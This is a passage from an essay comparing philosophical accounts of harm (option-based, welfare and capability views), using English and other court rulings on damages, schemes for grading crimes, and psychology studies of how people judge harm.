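Suppose a thief empties her larder on the first day and she can't get food anywhere else. He has taken away an option she didn't intend to use that week, and her body is no worse off. But she is no longer fasting in Sen's sense, because she couldn't eat if she wanted to.

Sen wanted to know what to compare when we ask whether one person is better off than another. He thought income was a poor guide, partly because a disabled person may need far more money than others to live about equally well. He didn't offer a theory of harm, but his work easily leads to the view that people are harmed when they lose capabilities, and the penal theorists Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg later drew on it to grade crimes.

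Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the approach alongside Sen, drew up a list of ten central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens, up to a minimum level:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, such as being able to love and grieve
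- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relations with animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

In general, she wants governments to secure the capability and let each person decide whether to use it. For example, someone with plenty to eat may still choose to fast.

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum would count all options equally. Sen counts only the functionings that people have "reason to value", and he leaves the choice and weighting of capabilities largely to public discussion. Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open, because some freedoms are central to a decent life, while others are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, or bad, such as the freedom of a business to pollute. Stephen McLeod and his co-authors make a similar distinction for the law, using the difference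 between needs and attitudes to separate conduct that harms people from conduct that merely affects them badly.

### Can options be counted?

It would be convenient to avoid such judgements and simply count options. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed in 1990 which assumptions lead to this. An opportunity set is the collection of options from which a person can choose one. The two economists wanted to rank these sets by how much freedom they offer, and they laid down three axioms:

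1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
2. Having two options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, the axioms imply that only the number of options matters, though each looks harmless on its own. For example, one traveller can take the train or the bus, and another can take a bicycle or a car. By the first axiom, the train alone ranks equally with the car alone, so by the third axiom, adding the bus to both makes {train, bus} rank equally with {bus, car}. The bus alone also ranks equally with the bicycle alone, so adding the car to both makes {bus, car} rank equally with {bicycle, car}. Therefore {train, bus} ranks equally with {bicycle, car}. The same method works for any two sets of equal size. Under the second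 axiom, two options rank above one, and the third axiom extends this to three above two, and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Sen objected that it ignores what the options are like. He found it odd to say that someone choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone whose three she considers good, excellent and superb. We can always add worthless options, such as cutting off our ears or jumping out of the window, but nobody would accept these as compensation for losing an option they valued. This is a problem for the first two axioms, because if the quality of options matters, sets with one option needn't offer equal freedom, and a second option that nobody could want may add none.

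A different problem with the third axiom is that it ignores how similar the options are. Having only a train and having only a blue car rank equally. If we add a red car to each, the axiom implies that a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. The number of options also depends on how we describe them. Going abroad could be one option or nearly two hundred, one for each country, so the theorem doesn't settle how much freedom someone loses when they lose their passport.

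One alternative is to value a set of options by its best option alone. This gives no credit for worthless extras, but it implies that losing any other option is no loss, so the woman who prefers fasting to eating loses nothing when the thief takes her food. Other economists have combined the number of options with their quality, or given credit for variety. Feinberg suggested also considering where options lead. He pictured a life as a railway network in which every unlocked switch is an open option. Locking a switch on the main line can close off far more of the network than locking one on a siding.

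All of these repairs require deciding how much each option matters, which is hard to do within the option-based account. If an option matters only when a person wants it now, losing an unwanted option does her no harm. If it matters whenever she could conceivably want it, even losing the option to scratch her left ear harms her. Raz, Sen and Nussbaum avoid both results by asking which options are worth having, but then harm no longer depends only on people's ability to pursue their goals, whatever those goals are.

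### A night of pain

Raz's account has most trouble explaining the harm in the night of agony, because he holds that pain is harmful only when it affects someone's options or projects, and the patient is fine by morning.

His defence is that severe and persistent pain is incapacitating. People in agony can't read, hold a conversation or make plans, and they may not be able to control their thoughts. On this view, pain blocks the pursuit of goals, and worse pain generally blocks more of it.

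That explains why agony is worse than a mild headache, but not why it is worse than a night under sedation. Suppose the patient forces himself to finish an important letter through the pain, while a sedated man in the next bed writes nothing. The patient in pain was better able to pursue his goals that night, but hardly anyone would call him the luckier of the two.

Another response is to agree that pain is bad but deny that it is a harm. Shiffrin notes that Raz and the rights philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson both do this, though they accept that pain gives us the same kind of moral reasons as harm does. She finds this awkward and, though sympathetic to Raz's account, thinks it tends to leave out "noxious, intrusive, but temporary conditions such as pain". Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, sees an apparent inconsistency between the account of well-being in Raz's book and his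 2012 lecture remarks about euthanasia, including for people in unremitting great pain.

Changing the label does not help Turner, because a night of agony seems to matter a great deal whether or not we call it a harm.

Feinberg's welfare interests include the absence of "absorbing pain and suffering", and the entry on the senses and thought in Nussbaum's list includes being able to avoid pain that does no good. The night of agony is therefore a harm on both accounts. The word "absorbing" suggests that Feinberg meant pain that crowds out everything else. If so, his theory may face the same question about sedation as Raz's. Nussbaum's entry has no such condition, but it treats freedom from pain as valuable in itself.

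### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and napping in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets and a hairnet, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. You need never know he was there. Ripstein argues that he has wronged you without harming you, because it is up to you who uses your bed, and that the law can rightly forbid such harmless acts.

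Feinberg allows for rare wrongs that set back nobody's interests, and the stranger's nap in your bed would be one of them. Raz would presumably agree that the nap is harmless, because it doesn't change your prospects. It is less clear what Shiffrin's view implies. If your will includes what you would object to if you knew about it, then the nap conflicts with your will, but it is hard to say whether the conflict is severe enough to count as harm.

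On a strict reading of "option", you lost very little, because you were out and could have ended the nap by coming home. A defender of the option-based account might reply that you lost the option of deciding who slept in your bed for that hour. But in that sense every violation of a right takes away an option, namely the option of having the right respected, so the account can count any wrong as a harm.

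People who are angry about the nap may be angry about a wrong rather than a harm, so their anger is poor evidence for any theory of harm. Rights are also a poor guide to how bad something is. The philosopher David Sobel argues that theories based on self-ownership seem to imply that trivial infringements, such as kicking up dust that lands on someone, are morally very significant. To explain why a beating is so much worse than a little dust, we have to consider what each does to the victim.

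### A passport nobody wanted

The accounts disagree most about the woman who doesn't care about losing her passport. If we count options, she loses as much as a keen traveller would. On Shiffrin's account, she loses nothing that matters, because a life at home doesn't conflict with her will.

Feinberg would probably find little or no harm either. She has no ulterior interest in travel, and her welfare interest in freedom from interference covers only "a certain amount" of freedom, which she may still have. He argues similarly in *Harm and Self-Interest* that corrupting a man makes him a worse person but harms him only if he had a stake in being good. Raz would ask whether she still has an adequate range of options, and she probably does. For Nussbaum, moving about freely is a central capability whether or not a person cares about it, so a serious restriction on travel could count as a loss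 even for someone who never goes anywhere.

Sen discusses a similar case in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), in which Kim decides to spend Sunday at home. In one version, thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter. In another, they order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves. In the second version Kim still does what he planned, but Sen thinks his opportunities have shrunk because he can no longer freely choose to stay at home.

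The thugs' involvement may largely explain why Kim seems to have been harmed in this example. If a snowdrift had blocked Kim's door until evening while he read by the fire, he would have lost the same option, but it would seem strange to say that the snow had harmed him.

Defenders of the option-based account can reply that the woman may want to travel one day. But the welfare account already covers that risk, which is close to zero if she is ninety-five and has always hated travelling. Anyone who thinks the clerk has harmed her even in that case must either value freedom of movement for its own sake, as Nussbaum does, or object to how the passport office has treated her.

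## What courts compensate and how crimes are graded

Courts decide how much money an injury is worth, and whoever sets criminal sentences has to rank crimes by how bad they are. These decisions are useful evidence about harm because judges give written reasons, money depends on the answer, and later judges can overrule a result that has come to look wrong. But a legal rule may exist because it is easy to apply, keeps insurance affordable, or makes people more careful. So we need to look at a court's reasons as well as whether it awarded compensation.

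### Victims who don't know what they have lost

When one person negligently injures another, English courts award money for "pain and suffering", which the victim feels, and for "loss of amenity", the loss of ordinary activities and pleasures such as walking or playing with one's children. Most victims suffer both, so judges often award a single sum. But a victim left unconscious by an accident loses these activities and pleasures without feeling pain.

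The leading English case is *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963). A road accident had left Phyllis Shephard, who was 41, paralysed in all four limbs and barely conscious, with about five years to live. The Court of Appeal had earlier approved £15,000 in *Wise v Kaye* for a woman of 20 who was wholly unconscious and would never learn what had happened to her. Shephard's trial judge awarded £17,500, reasoning that she was worse off because she must have some knowledge of her condition. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the award by three to two.

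Lord Morris, in the majority, said that unconsciousness spares a victim pain and anguish but does not remove "the actuality of the deprivations". Lord Pearce thought happiness was the wrong guide, because a man who loses a leg has suffered that loss even if he is as happy reading by the fire as he would have been playing golf.

Pearce's golfer is a better test of the accounts of harm than Shephard. Shephard had lost years of good experiences as well as nearly all her abilities, so the deprivation account explains her award as easily as the option-based account does. The golfer has lost abilities but, by assumption, no happiness. If he deserves compensation for more than his pain, then hedonism is wrong about harm, though an objective list theory could count being able to walk as good in itself. But Pearce also had a practical reason to reject a method based on happiness. He thought it would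 be "nebulous, variable and subjective", and nobody wanted trials that gave the most money to the plaintiff who looked unhappiest.

Lord Reid dissented, although his description of the loss is the closest of all to Turner's. He thought an injured man's real loss was "those opportunities to lead a full and normal life" that he no longer had, rather than the leg itself. It would be odd to say that a court was paying a man for his damaged liver rather than for what the damage stopped him doing. But Reid also thought that how a man feels about his loss generally matters more to him than the loss itself, and so largely determines how bad the injury is. Someone who feels nothing should therefore get less compensation, but still some.

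In *Skelton v Collins*, the High Court of Australia sided with the dissenters by four to one. Justice Kitto argued that what matters is the value of the deprivations, and that a man who will never have another experience is in the same position as a dead one. Justice Menzies, dissenting, thought unconsciousness was the greatest incapacity. He found it odd that a disabled man should get £15,000 if he was conscious but only £5,000 if the same accident had also destroyed his mind.

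In *Tan Kok Lam (next friend to Teng Eng) v Hong Choon Peng* (2001), the Singapore Court of Appeal followed the English majority. A motorcycle had knocked down Teng Eng, a 67-year-old woman, and left her in a persistent vegetative state. The trial judge cut her award for loss of amenity from $80,000 to $21,000 because she couldn't feel the loss, and the appeal judges restored the $80,000. They imagined an accident in which someone loses both a leg and his mental faculties. They said he should surely get something substantial for the leg, and if so, it makes no sense to refuse it for the mind.

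Even in England, though, a victim's awareness affects the award. Under the guidelines judges use, awards for permanently unaware victims fall well below the usual range for very severe brain damage, because they include nothing for suffering.

New York's highest court took the opposite view of lost enjoyment in 1989. Emma McDougald, who was 31, suffered oxygen deprivation during a Caesarean section and fell into a permanent coma. Her doctors said she was aware of nothing, while her family offered evidence that she responded to some stimuli. The trial judge told the jurors that awareness was irrelevant to the loss of life's pleasures, and they awarded $3.5 million for it, on top of $1 million for conscious pain and suffering. (He later replaced both with a single award of $2 million.)

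The court voted five to two to order a new trial on this part of the damages. Chief Judge Wachtler held that a victim must have "some level of awareness" to recover anything for lost enjoyment. He reasoned that damages exist to compensate, and that money is no use to someone who can't spend it or even enjoy giving it away. He acknowledged the paradox that a doctor who does more damage to a patient's brain may pay less, but he thought the urge to correct it came from a desire to punish.

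Judge Titone, dissenting in *McDougald v. Garber*, replied that losing the capacity to enjoy life is an objective fact, like losing an eye, whether or not the victim can grasp it. He also pointed out that the test doesn't fit Wachtler's reason for it, since a patient with slight awareness can recover full damages even though she may be no more able to benefit from the money than a patient with none.

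Titone seems right about the test. But even if Wachtler was right, his argument concerns what money can do for McDougald, not whether anyone harmed her. A judge could deny her the money and still think that something terrible had happened to her. The English decisions are better evidence about harm because the judges refused to consider what the victim could do with the money.

### Happiness that comes back

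American lawyers often call compensation for lost enjoyment of life "hedonic damages". Despite the name, a common definition covers limits on both a person's ability to take part in normal activities and the pleasure she gets from them. Judges seldom have to choose between the two. In 1961, for example, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a jury had awarded too little to a man who had lost his senses of taste and smell, and with them the pleasure of eating.

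The difference became important when psychologists reported that many people regain much of their earlier happiness after a disabling injury. Law professors Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, describe a Texas case in which an escalator took off three of a four-year-old boy's toes. By the trial, he was a happy child who played many sports. The jury still awarded $6 million for physical impairment, which the judge cut to $1.8 million. They also quote handbooks that advise lawyers to keep a disabled client out of the courtroom, partly because clients who have adjusted to their injuries are unconvincing when they testify about their suffering.

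On behalf of disabled people, Bagenstos and Schlanger would abolish damages for enjoyment lost through disability. They argue that courts encourage pity, make it harder for people to adjust, and distract from the inaccessible buildings and hostile attitudes that cause much of the harm when they assume that a disability must ruin a person's enjoyment of life. Bagenstos and Schlanger would still allow damages for physical pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and exclusion from social life, and they think the total might be higher than it is now.

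The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Illusory Losses*, agrees that juries tend to overestimate how unhappy injured people are, because a trial directs attention to the injury, whereas the injured person spends most of the day thinking about other things. Chronic pain, anxiety and depression are exceptions, because people can't help noticing them. But he argues that people can lose capabilities without losing happiness, and that courts should compensate them for this too. Ubel and Loewenstein (2008), in *Pain and suffering awards*, argue similarly that if courts paid only for suffering, they would award little for blindness or paraplegia, yet people legitimately care about what they can do, even when it doesn't affect how happy they are.

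Bagenstos and Schlanger are uneasy with talk of lost capabilities. Sen wrote that a cheerful disabled person is still "really much more deprived" in terms of what he can do. They object that this treats life without a disability as the neutral baseline. Wheelchair racers finish marathons well ahead of the runners, and a blind person who knows Braille can read in the dark. A wheelchair user's ability to get to work depends largely on whether the buses are accessible.

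This reply changes which options a disabled person is said to have lost, and who is to blame for the loss, but it doesn't show that losing options is unimportant. Much of the spending Bagenstos and Schlanger support would give people options back. For example, money for a ramp would let a plaintiff get into her office again.

Compensation is harder to settle when no equipment can restore the lost ability. Suppose a pianist loses a hand and, after a bad year, is as contented as before. Sunstein would compensate her for no longer being able to play. Bagenstos and Schlanger would refuse any award based on her supposed unhappiness, but they leave open whether a court could pay her for the impairment itself. So none of them clearly denies that she has lost something besides happiness. Their agreement is weak evidence of how the public judges harm, because they are scholars arguing about what courts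 should do.

Jurors are closer to ordinary opinion. Trial Magazine, a publication for trial lawyers, reports research in which jurors awarded more for pain and suffering the more they considered how an injury interfered with the plaintiff's life. That fits the option-based account, but interference also makes people unhappy, and jurors may find interference easier to put a price on.

*Measuring damages for lost enjoyment of life* (Poser, Bornstein and McGorty, 2003) reports a mock-jury experiment in which telling jurors about lost enjoyment raised their awards only if they also had to write down a separate sum for it. Wachtler had predicted that separate awards would raise the total. An award that depends on the layout of a form is a poor measure of how bad people think a loss is.

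Scholars also disagree about what the money is for. Feldman (2005), in *Loss*, holds that all such damages repair losses of individual well-being. On that view, Sunstein's capabilities would be part of welfare rather than an alternative to it. *Pain and Suffering*, an article on the rationale for these awards, lists other possible aims, including deterring careless people and giving victims the insurance they would have chosen to buy. The right sum may depend on the aim. For example, someone who dreads a coma more than almost anything might still buy little insurance against one, since the money would do her no good.

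### Paying for a lost choice

All these victims had lost some bodily function. A purer test of the option-based account is a claim for a lost choice alone.

Karina Rees was severely visually impaired and wanted a sterilisation because she feared she would be unable to look after a child. The surgeon performed it negligently, and she later gave birth to a healthy son. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), the House of Lords voted four to three against making the hospital pay towards his upbringing. The majority gave her a fixed £15,000 instead. Lord Bingham explained that the hospital's negligence had denied her the opportunity to live her life as she had wished and planned.

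The sum is the same whether a parent is devastated or delighted by the child, so it can't measure lost happiness. But Rees wanted the option she lost and had gone to hospital to use it, so the award fits the view that unfulfilled desires are bad for people just as well as it fits the option-based account. Bingham also said that he did not intend the money as compensation, and the dissenters doubted that it was for judges to create such an award.

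Later courts have refused to extend the idea. *Shaw v Kovac* (2017) concerned William Ewan, an 86-year-old who died after a heart-valve operation to which he had not given informed consent. His daughter asked for a separate sum for his loss of autonomy, on top of the ordinary damages. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because doctors' duty to inform patients already protects autonomy, and because a court can increase the ordinary award if a patient is distressed at having had no real choice. English courts will therefore compensate patients for the suffering a lost choice causes, but generally not for the loss of choice itself.

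The Supreme Court of Israel went further in *Daaka v Carmel Hospital* (1999). A woman who had come in for a leg operation signed a consent form for a shoulder biopsy when she was already sedated for surgery. The biopsy left her shoulder disabled. Most of the judges thought she would probably have agreed even if the doctors had asked her properly, so they awarded her nothing for the shoulder. They still awarded her 15,000 shekels because the doctors had denied her the chance to decide. Courts rarely award more than a token sum for the loss of an option that the claimant would probably not have used.

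English judges are much less generous about unused options. In 1988 the House of Lords held that people can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it. Someone who sleeps through an hour in a locked room therefore has a valid claim against whoever locked the door. But Lord Griffiths added that someone who neither knew of the imprisonment nor was harmed by it could normally expect only nominal damages, a token sum that marks a violation of rights. He evidently thought that a person could lose the option of leaving a room without being harmed. The law still protects that option, much as Ripstein thought it could forbid a harmless nap in someone else's bed.

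*Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019) is an even closer parallel to the unused passport. Perry, a retired miner with a hand condition, said he had missed the chance to claim for help with jobs such as gardening and decorating because his solicitors gave him bad advice. The UK Supreme Court held that he first had to prove he would have made an honest claim, not just that he could have made a claim. The trial judge had found that Perry could still do the jobs himself and so would not have made an honest claim. Perry therefore got nothing.

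By that reasoning, a court would award little or nothing to the man whose passport a clerk cancelled by mistake, since he was never going to travel. But the need for proof is part of the explanation here too, because if courts paid for every lost option, anyone could sue over opportunities they had never thought of using.

### Lost chances and lost years

Lawyers also speak of the "loss of a chance". A chance is a probability that something good will happen, whether or not the person can do anything about it, so losing one is usually different from losing an option.

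In *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient would have had a 37.5 percent chance of survival with proper care, and put the full damages for his death at $875,000. The state's highest court approved a proportionate award:

0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125

This sum is the patient's expected loss of welfare, expressed in money. It depends on how likely the lost future was and how much it was worth, not on how many things he could have done in it.

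English courts reject this calculation in most medical cases. When a hospital missed a 13-year-old boy's hip injury for five days, the trial judge found a 75 percent chance that he would have become disabled anyway and awarded him a quarter of £46,000. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), the House of Lords overturned the £11,500 award because he had not shown that prompt treatment would probably have saved the hip. Yet in 1911, an English court let an actress keep £100 for losing the chance to compete in the final of a beauty contest. The difference comes from rules about proving causes and from worry about what hospitals would have to pay, so it doesn't show which loss English people consider worse.

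In *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), the UK Supreme Court ruled by four to one that young children whose lives are shortened by negligence can claim for the income they would have received in the years they lost. Adults could already do so, but a 1981 decision, which the court overruled, had barred young children. Negligence at birth had left the claimant, a girl, with a severe brain injury and a life expectancy of 29. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded* (2026), both sides agreed that she would otherwise have gained qualifications, worked until she was 68 and drawn a pension.

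Lady Rose dissented. According to the New Law Journal's *'Lost years' precedent overturned* (2026), she saw a risk of unfairness to defendants because courts might award more when a child came from a successful family, but default to average earnings when the family was unsuccessful.

The decision fits the deprivation account well, because the girl will not be there to miss the income, and the court measures what she *would* have earned rather than the range of careers she could have chosen. But the ruling covers only lost earnings. She can't recover damages for the lost years themselves, because in 1982 Parliament abolished damages for loss of life expectancy, except for the suffering that comes from knowing about it. The wages are easier to calculate, though no one thinks they are the greater loss.

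### A method for grading crimes

Civil courts can treat each victim separately, but legislators have to set penalties for whole types of crime. They therefore need a way to compare the harm of a burglary with that of a broken nose. In *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991), von Hirsch and Jareborg, the penal theorists who drew on Sen, proposed grading a crime by how much it typically reduces the victim's living standard. By this they meant the resources and capabilities people ordinarily need for a good life, including things money can't buy.

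Their method has four steps:

1. Identify which interests the crime typically affects: physical integrity (health, safety and freedom from pain), material support and comfort, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy.
2. Decide what level of life it threatens for each one. The levels are bare subsistence, minimal well-being, adequate well-being, and a significant improvement on an adequate life. The more basic the level, the worse the crime.
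3. Convert the result into a position on a scale of harm, from lesser to grave.
4. Lower it if the crime only risked or threatened the harm.

The offender's culpability comes in separately. Here is how the method might apply to a burglar who breaks into an empty house and steals a television and a laptop:

| Interest | Typical effect | Level affected |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integrity | None, because nobody is at home | None |
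| Material support and comfort | The household is less comfortable but can manage | Significant improvement |
| Freedom from humiliation | Little or none | None |
| Privacy and autonomy | A stranger has gone through the bedrooms | Adequate well-being |

The ratings are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably rate the invasion of privacy one level higher. On these ratings, the invasion of privacy adds more to the seriousness of burglary than the stolen goods do, and the crime falls around the middle of the scale. Stealing the same laptop from a parked car would rank lower. If the burglar threatened the owner with a knife, her survival would be at stake, although the fourth step would lower the rating if he didn't use the knife.

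Von Hirsch and Jareborg's way of grading crimes is closer to the option-based account than anything in the law of damages. The grade doesn't depend on how soon the victim feels better or whether she ever watched the stolen television. But they also list pain and humiliation as harms in their own right, so a night of agony would count even if the victim could do everything she wanted the next day.

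Lawmakers may have practical reasons to grade crimes by their effect on a typical victim, even if they think losing an option matters more when the victim wanted it. A burglar usually can't know what his victim cares about, and a penalty that depended on her ambitions would be unpredictable and arguably unfair.

Sentencing practice gives more weight to feelings. England's sentencing guideline for domestic burglary treats an unusually severe emotional impact on the victim as a sign of greater harm, alongside violence and substantial loss or damage. So if two burglars take the same things from similar houses, a judge can treat one burglary as more harmful because the victim is now too frightened to sleep. The option-based account could explain this only to the extent that the fear stops the victim from doing things.

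### How the public ranks crimes

In the 1977 National Survey of Crime Severity, about 60,000 Americans rated descriptions of crimes against stealing a bicycle from the street, which had a score of 10. A bomb that killed 20 people in a public building scored 72, and a child playing truant scored 0.2.

The survey asked about "seriousness", which could mean how much damage a crime does or how wicked it is. Mark Warr separated the two in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?* (1989) by asking Dallas residents to rate crimes for seriousness, wrongness and harmfulness. Wrongness and harmfulness usually rose together, but people rated some crimes as more wrong than harmful and others as more harmful than wrong. Some respondents considered all the crimes about equally wrong and relied on harm to tell them apart. *Public perceptions of the seriousness of crime* (2020), a Belgian survey by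 Adriaenssen, Paoli and colleagues, found that seriousness followed perceived wrongness more closely than harm.

A ranking of crimes by seriousness is therefore not a ranking by harm. People may condemn the cinema owner who chained the fire exit shut as severely as someone who injured a customer, without believing that the owner harmed anybody. Warr's harmfulness ratings are more relevant, but they don't show why respondents gave them. Someone who rates a blinding as more harmful than a bruise may be thinking of what the victim can no longer do, or of how miserable the victim will be.

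## Experiments on what people judge harmful

Psychologists study why people judge one thing more harmful than another by writing short stories, changing a detail such as who gets hurt or how, and comparing people's answers. But many of these studies ask how wrong an act is, or whom it would be worst to hurt, rather than how much harm the victim suffers.

### An agent and a vulnerable victim

People who read the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" automatically judge that the man did something immoral, even though "gish" isn't a word. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) attribute this to the sentence's structure, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (the one acted on), and call the theory dyadic because it involves these two parties.

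On this theory, how strongly people condemn an act depends largely on how harmful it looks to them, but also on whether it breaks a norm and stirs up bad feelings. An act looks most harmful when the agent can obviously think and plan, the victim can obviously feel, and the agent has clearly caused the damage. People are therefore outraged by a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face, but they don't generally condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant. When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90 percent named something harmful, such as murder or abuse.

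Schein and Gray's sense of "harm" is narrower than the ordinary one because it excludes accidents, such as a falling tree breaking a man's leg. Their idea of damage is very broad and includes physical destruction, mental suffering and even the defilement of a soul. A defender of the option-based account could accept their whole theory and add that the damage consists of lost options.

But some of the stories that researchers use to measure moral judgment don't fit that addition well. In one, an adult sticks a pin into a child's hand. Liberals and conservatives both condemn such acts, although the child can still do everything she could do before. The pinprick is a very small version of the night of agony. The story isn't decisive evidence, because readers may be reacting more to the adult's cruelty than to the harm to the child.

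Schein and Gray also think that seeing harm in an act leads people to judge it immoral, and that judging it immoral leads them to see harm in it. If they're right, any experiment with a villain partly measures disapproval, even when the question is about harm. Hanna suspected something similar of philosophers' intuitions about the Joker and the golf clubs.

### The capacity to feel

Most people who had to hurt either a baby or a robot would presumably choose the robot. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) looked for the pattern behind such choices. On their website, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys that compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, several adults, a frog, a chimpanzee, a robot and God. Each survey used a single question for every pair, such as which character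 was more able to feel pain.

The questions covered 18 mental capacities, and the answers fell into two groups. One group, called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. The other, called agency, included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents saw God, for example, as having a lot of agency but little experience.

Other respondents said which character they would find it more painful to harm. Across the 13 characters, reluctance to harm had a correlation of 0.85 with experience but only 0.26 with agency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Deserving punishment had a correlation of only 0.22 with experience but 0.82 with agency.

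Most of these respondents were probably American, but the link with feeling also appears in other countries. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) reports a study of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, how much moral consideration participants thought a being deserved depended most closely on its perceived capacity to feel pleasure and pain (sentience).

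Such correlations don't prove that seeing someone as able to suffer makes people more protective, but Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray have some evidence that it does. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), they changed people's assumptions about how vulnerable certain targets were, and this changed people's moral evaluations.

These findings are a problem for the view that harm is only the loss of ability to pursue one's goals, because a being can have goals and options without feeling anything. A chess program has the goal of winning, and deleting its queen moves makes it much less able to win. On this view, the program would be a clear victim, and so would Turner's pebble-loving robots, whether or not they had feelings. People who protect others mainly because those others can feel would be unlikely to see the program or the robots as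 victims.

A defender of the option-based account can reply that the surveys show only which beings people think can be harmed, and leave open what the harm consists of. Only people who own something can be victims of theft, but theft consists of taking things. Similarly, perhaps only a being with feelings can be harmed, but the harm consists of losing options. This reply is fair, but it gives up the purely option-based account, since feelings now determine whose options count.

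The defender can also point out that "experience" in the 2007 survey included desire as well as the capacity for pleasure and pain, and a creature that wants things has goals. So some of the reluctance to harm characters with a lot of experience may have been reluctance to frustrate their goals.

### Agency, character and injustice

Other researchers think Gray and his co-authors understate the importance of agency. *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) reports experiments in which experience and agency each affected how much moral standing laypeople gave a being. Sytsma and Machery suggest that this is why one philosophical tradition stresses pain and pleasure and another stresses complex thought and ways of living.

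That helps the option-based account less than it might seem, because agency is the capacity to think and plan, whereas options are things a person could actually do. A prisoner in solitary confinement has as much agency as her guard but far fewer options. Someone could also believe that clever creatures deserve special protection and still think pain is the worst thing that can happen to them.

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, found that people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, regardless of how intelligent the animals were or how much they could suffer. In six studies, *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* found that people also gave less moral standing to agents who had done harm, and traced this to participants seeing them as less capable of agency. We can't learn much about what harm is from either result. People may just care less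 about kicking a snake that bites people, even though it presumably suffers as much as a harmless snake would.

Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, argue that a harmful act seems wrong when it seems unjust. For example, a boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in a fair fight hurts him as badly as a mugger would, but far fewer people would say the boxer did something wrong. Kürthy and Sousa were responding to the psychologists Royzman and Borislow, who had tested the conditions proposed so far for when people consider harm immoral and found harmful acts that met each condition but weren't considered immoral. Kürthy and Sousa measured perceived injustice in one study and varied it in another, and both studies supported their view.

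### Torture or a painless death

Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, came close to comparing the harm of suffering with the harm of losing options. They asked 149 people in the United States and Canada to compare two sadists. One shoots random victims in the head, killing them instantly and painlessly. The other captures his victims, tortures them for a short time and lets them go. The victims were people for some participants and animals for others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), where 4 meant that neither was worse.

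The average rating was 3.00 for animals and 4.53 for people. A painless killing takes away all of a person's options, whereas a torture victim may recover most of theirs. If people judged harm by lost options, and wrongness by harm, they should have rated killing a person as much more wrong than torturing one, but 4.53 is only about half a point above the midpoint.

In the second study, even that small lead disappeared. 161 students at the University of Warwick compared torture and killing for 22 victims, half of them human, on a six-point scale. They judged torture worse for every animal and, on average, for the humans. They did not clearly judge either one worse when the victim was a doctor, an accountant, a teacher or a chief executive. For the other seven humans, including a bus driver, a baby and the students themselves, they judged torture worse.

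Neither account predicts such a close result, so it doesn't simply support the welfare account. Killing someone who would have lived happily for another forty years deprives her of a great deal of welfare, quite possibly more than a short period of torture does, even counting the nightmares afterwards. The students were probably judging how cruel the sadists were as well as how much their victims lost. In a third study, with 163 Warwick students, participants thought it worse to kill a person than to torture one but wanted a harsher punishment for the torturer. Myers and colleagues suggest that torture may seem to reveal more about a criminal's character.

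The differences between victims are more informative, because the cruelty stays roughly the same. Students in the second study also rated each victim from 1 to 5 for agency and for experience. Each extra point of agency moved their answers 0.21 points towards judging killing worse, and each extra point of experience moved them 0.12 points towards judging torture worse. People apparently think death is especially bad for someone who can make plans. We would expect this on the option-based account if it counts present goals, since a planner has more goals for death to thwart. But planners may also have more welfare to lose, because death cuts off everything they were looking forward to.

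The effect of agency is small, and the third study, which used a different method, did not detect it. In that study, one group compared killings and another compared tortures, with each pair of victims drawn from a person and six animals. Participants condemned both crimes more strongly when the victim seemed more able to feel (experience). They also condemned crimes against the person more strongly than the victim's perceived mind could explain, mainly when the crime was killing. However, ratings of agency and experience were so closely related (a correlation of 0.82) that their effects were hard to separate.

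### Deaths at different ages

In the second study, students leaned clearly towards judging torture worse than killing when the victim was a baby or a child, but were about evenly divided when the victim was an accountant. The plain version of the deprivation account implies the opposite pattern. A baby has more years ahead than an accountant, so killing should seem worse, relative to torture, when the victim is the baby.

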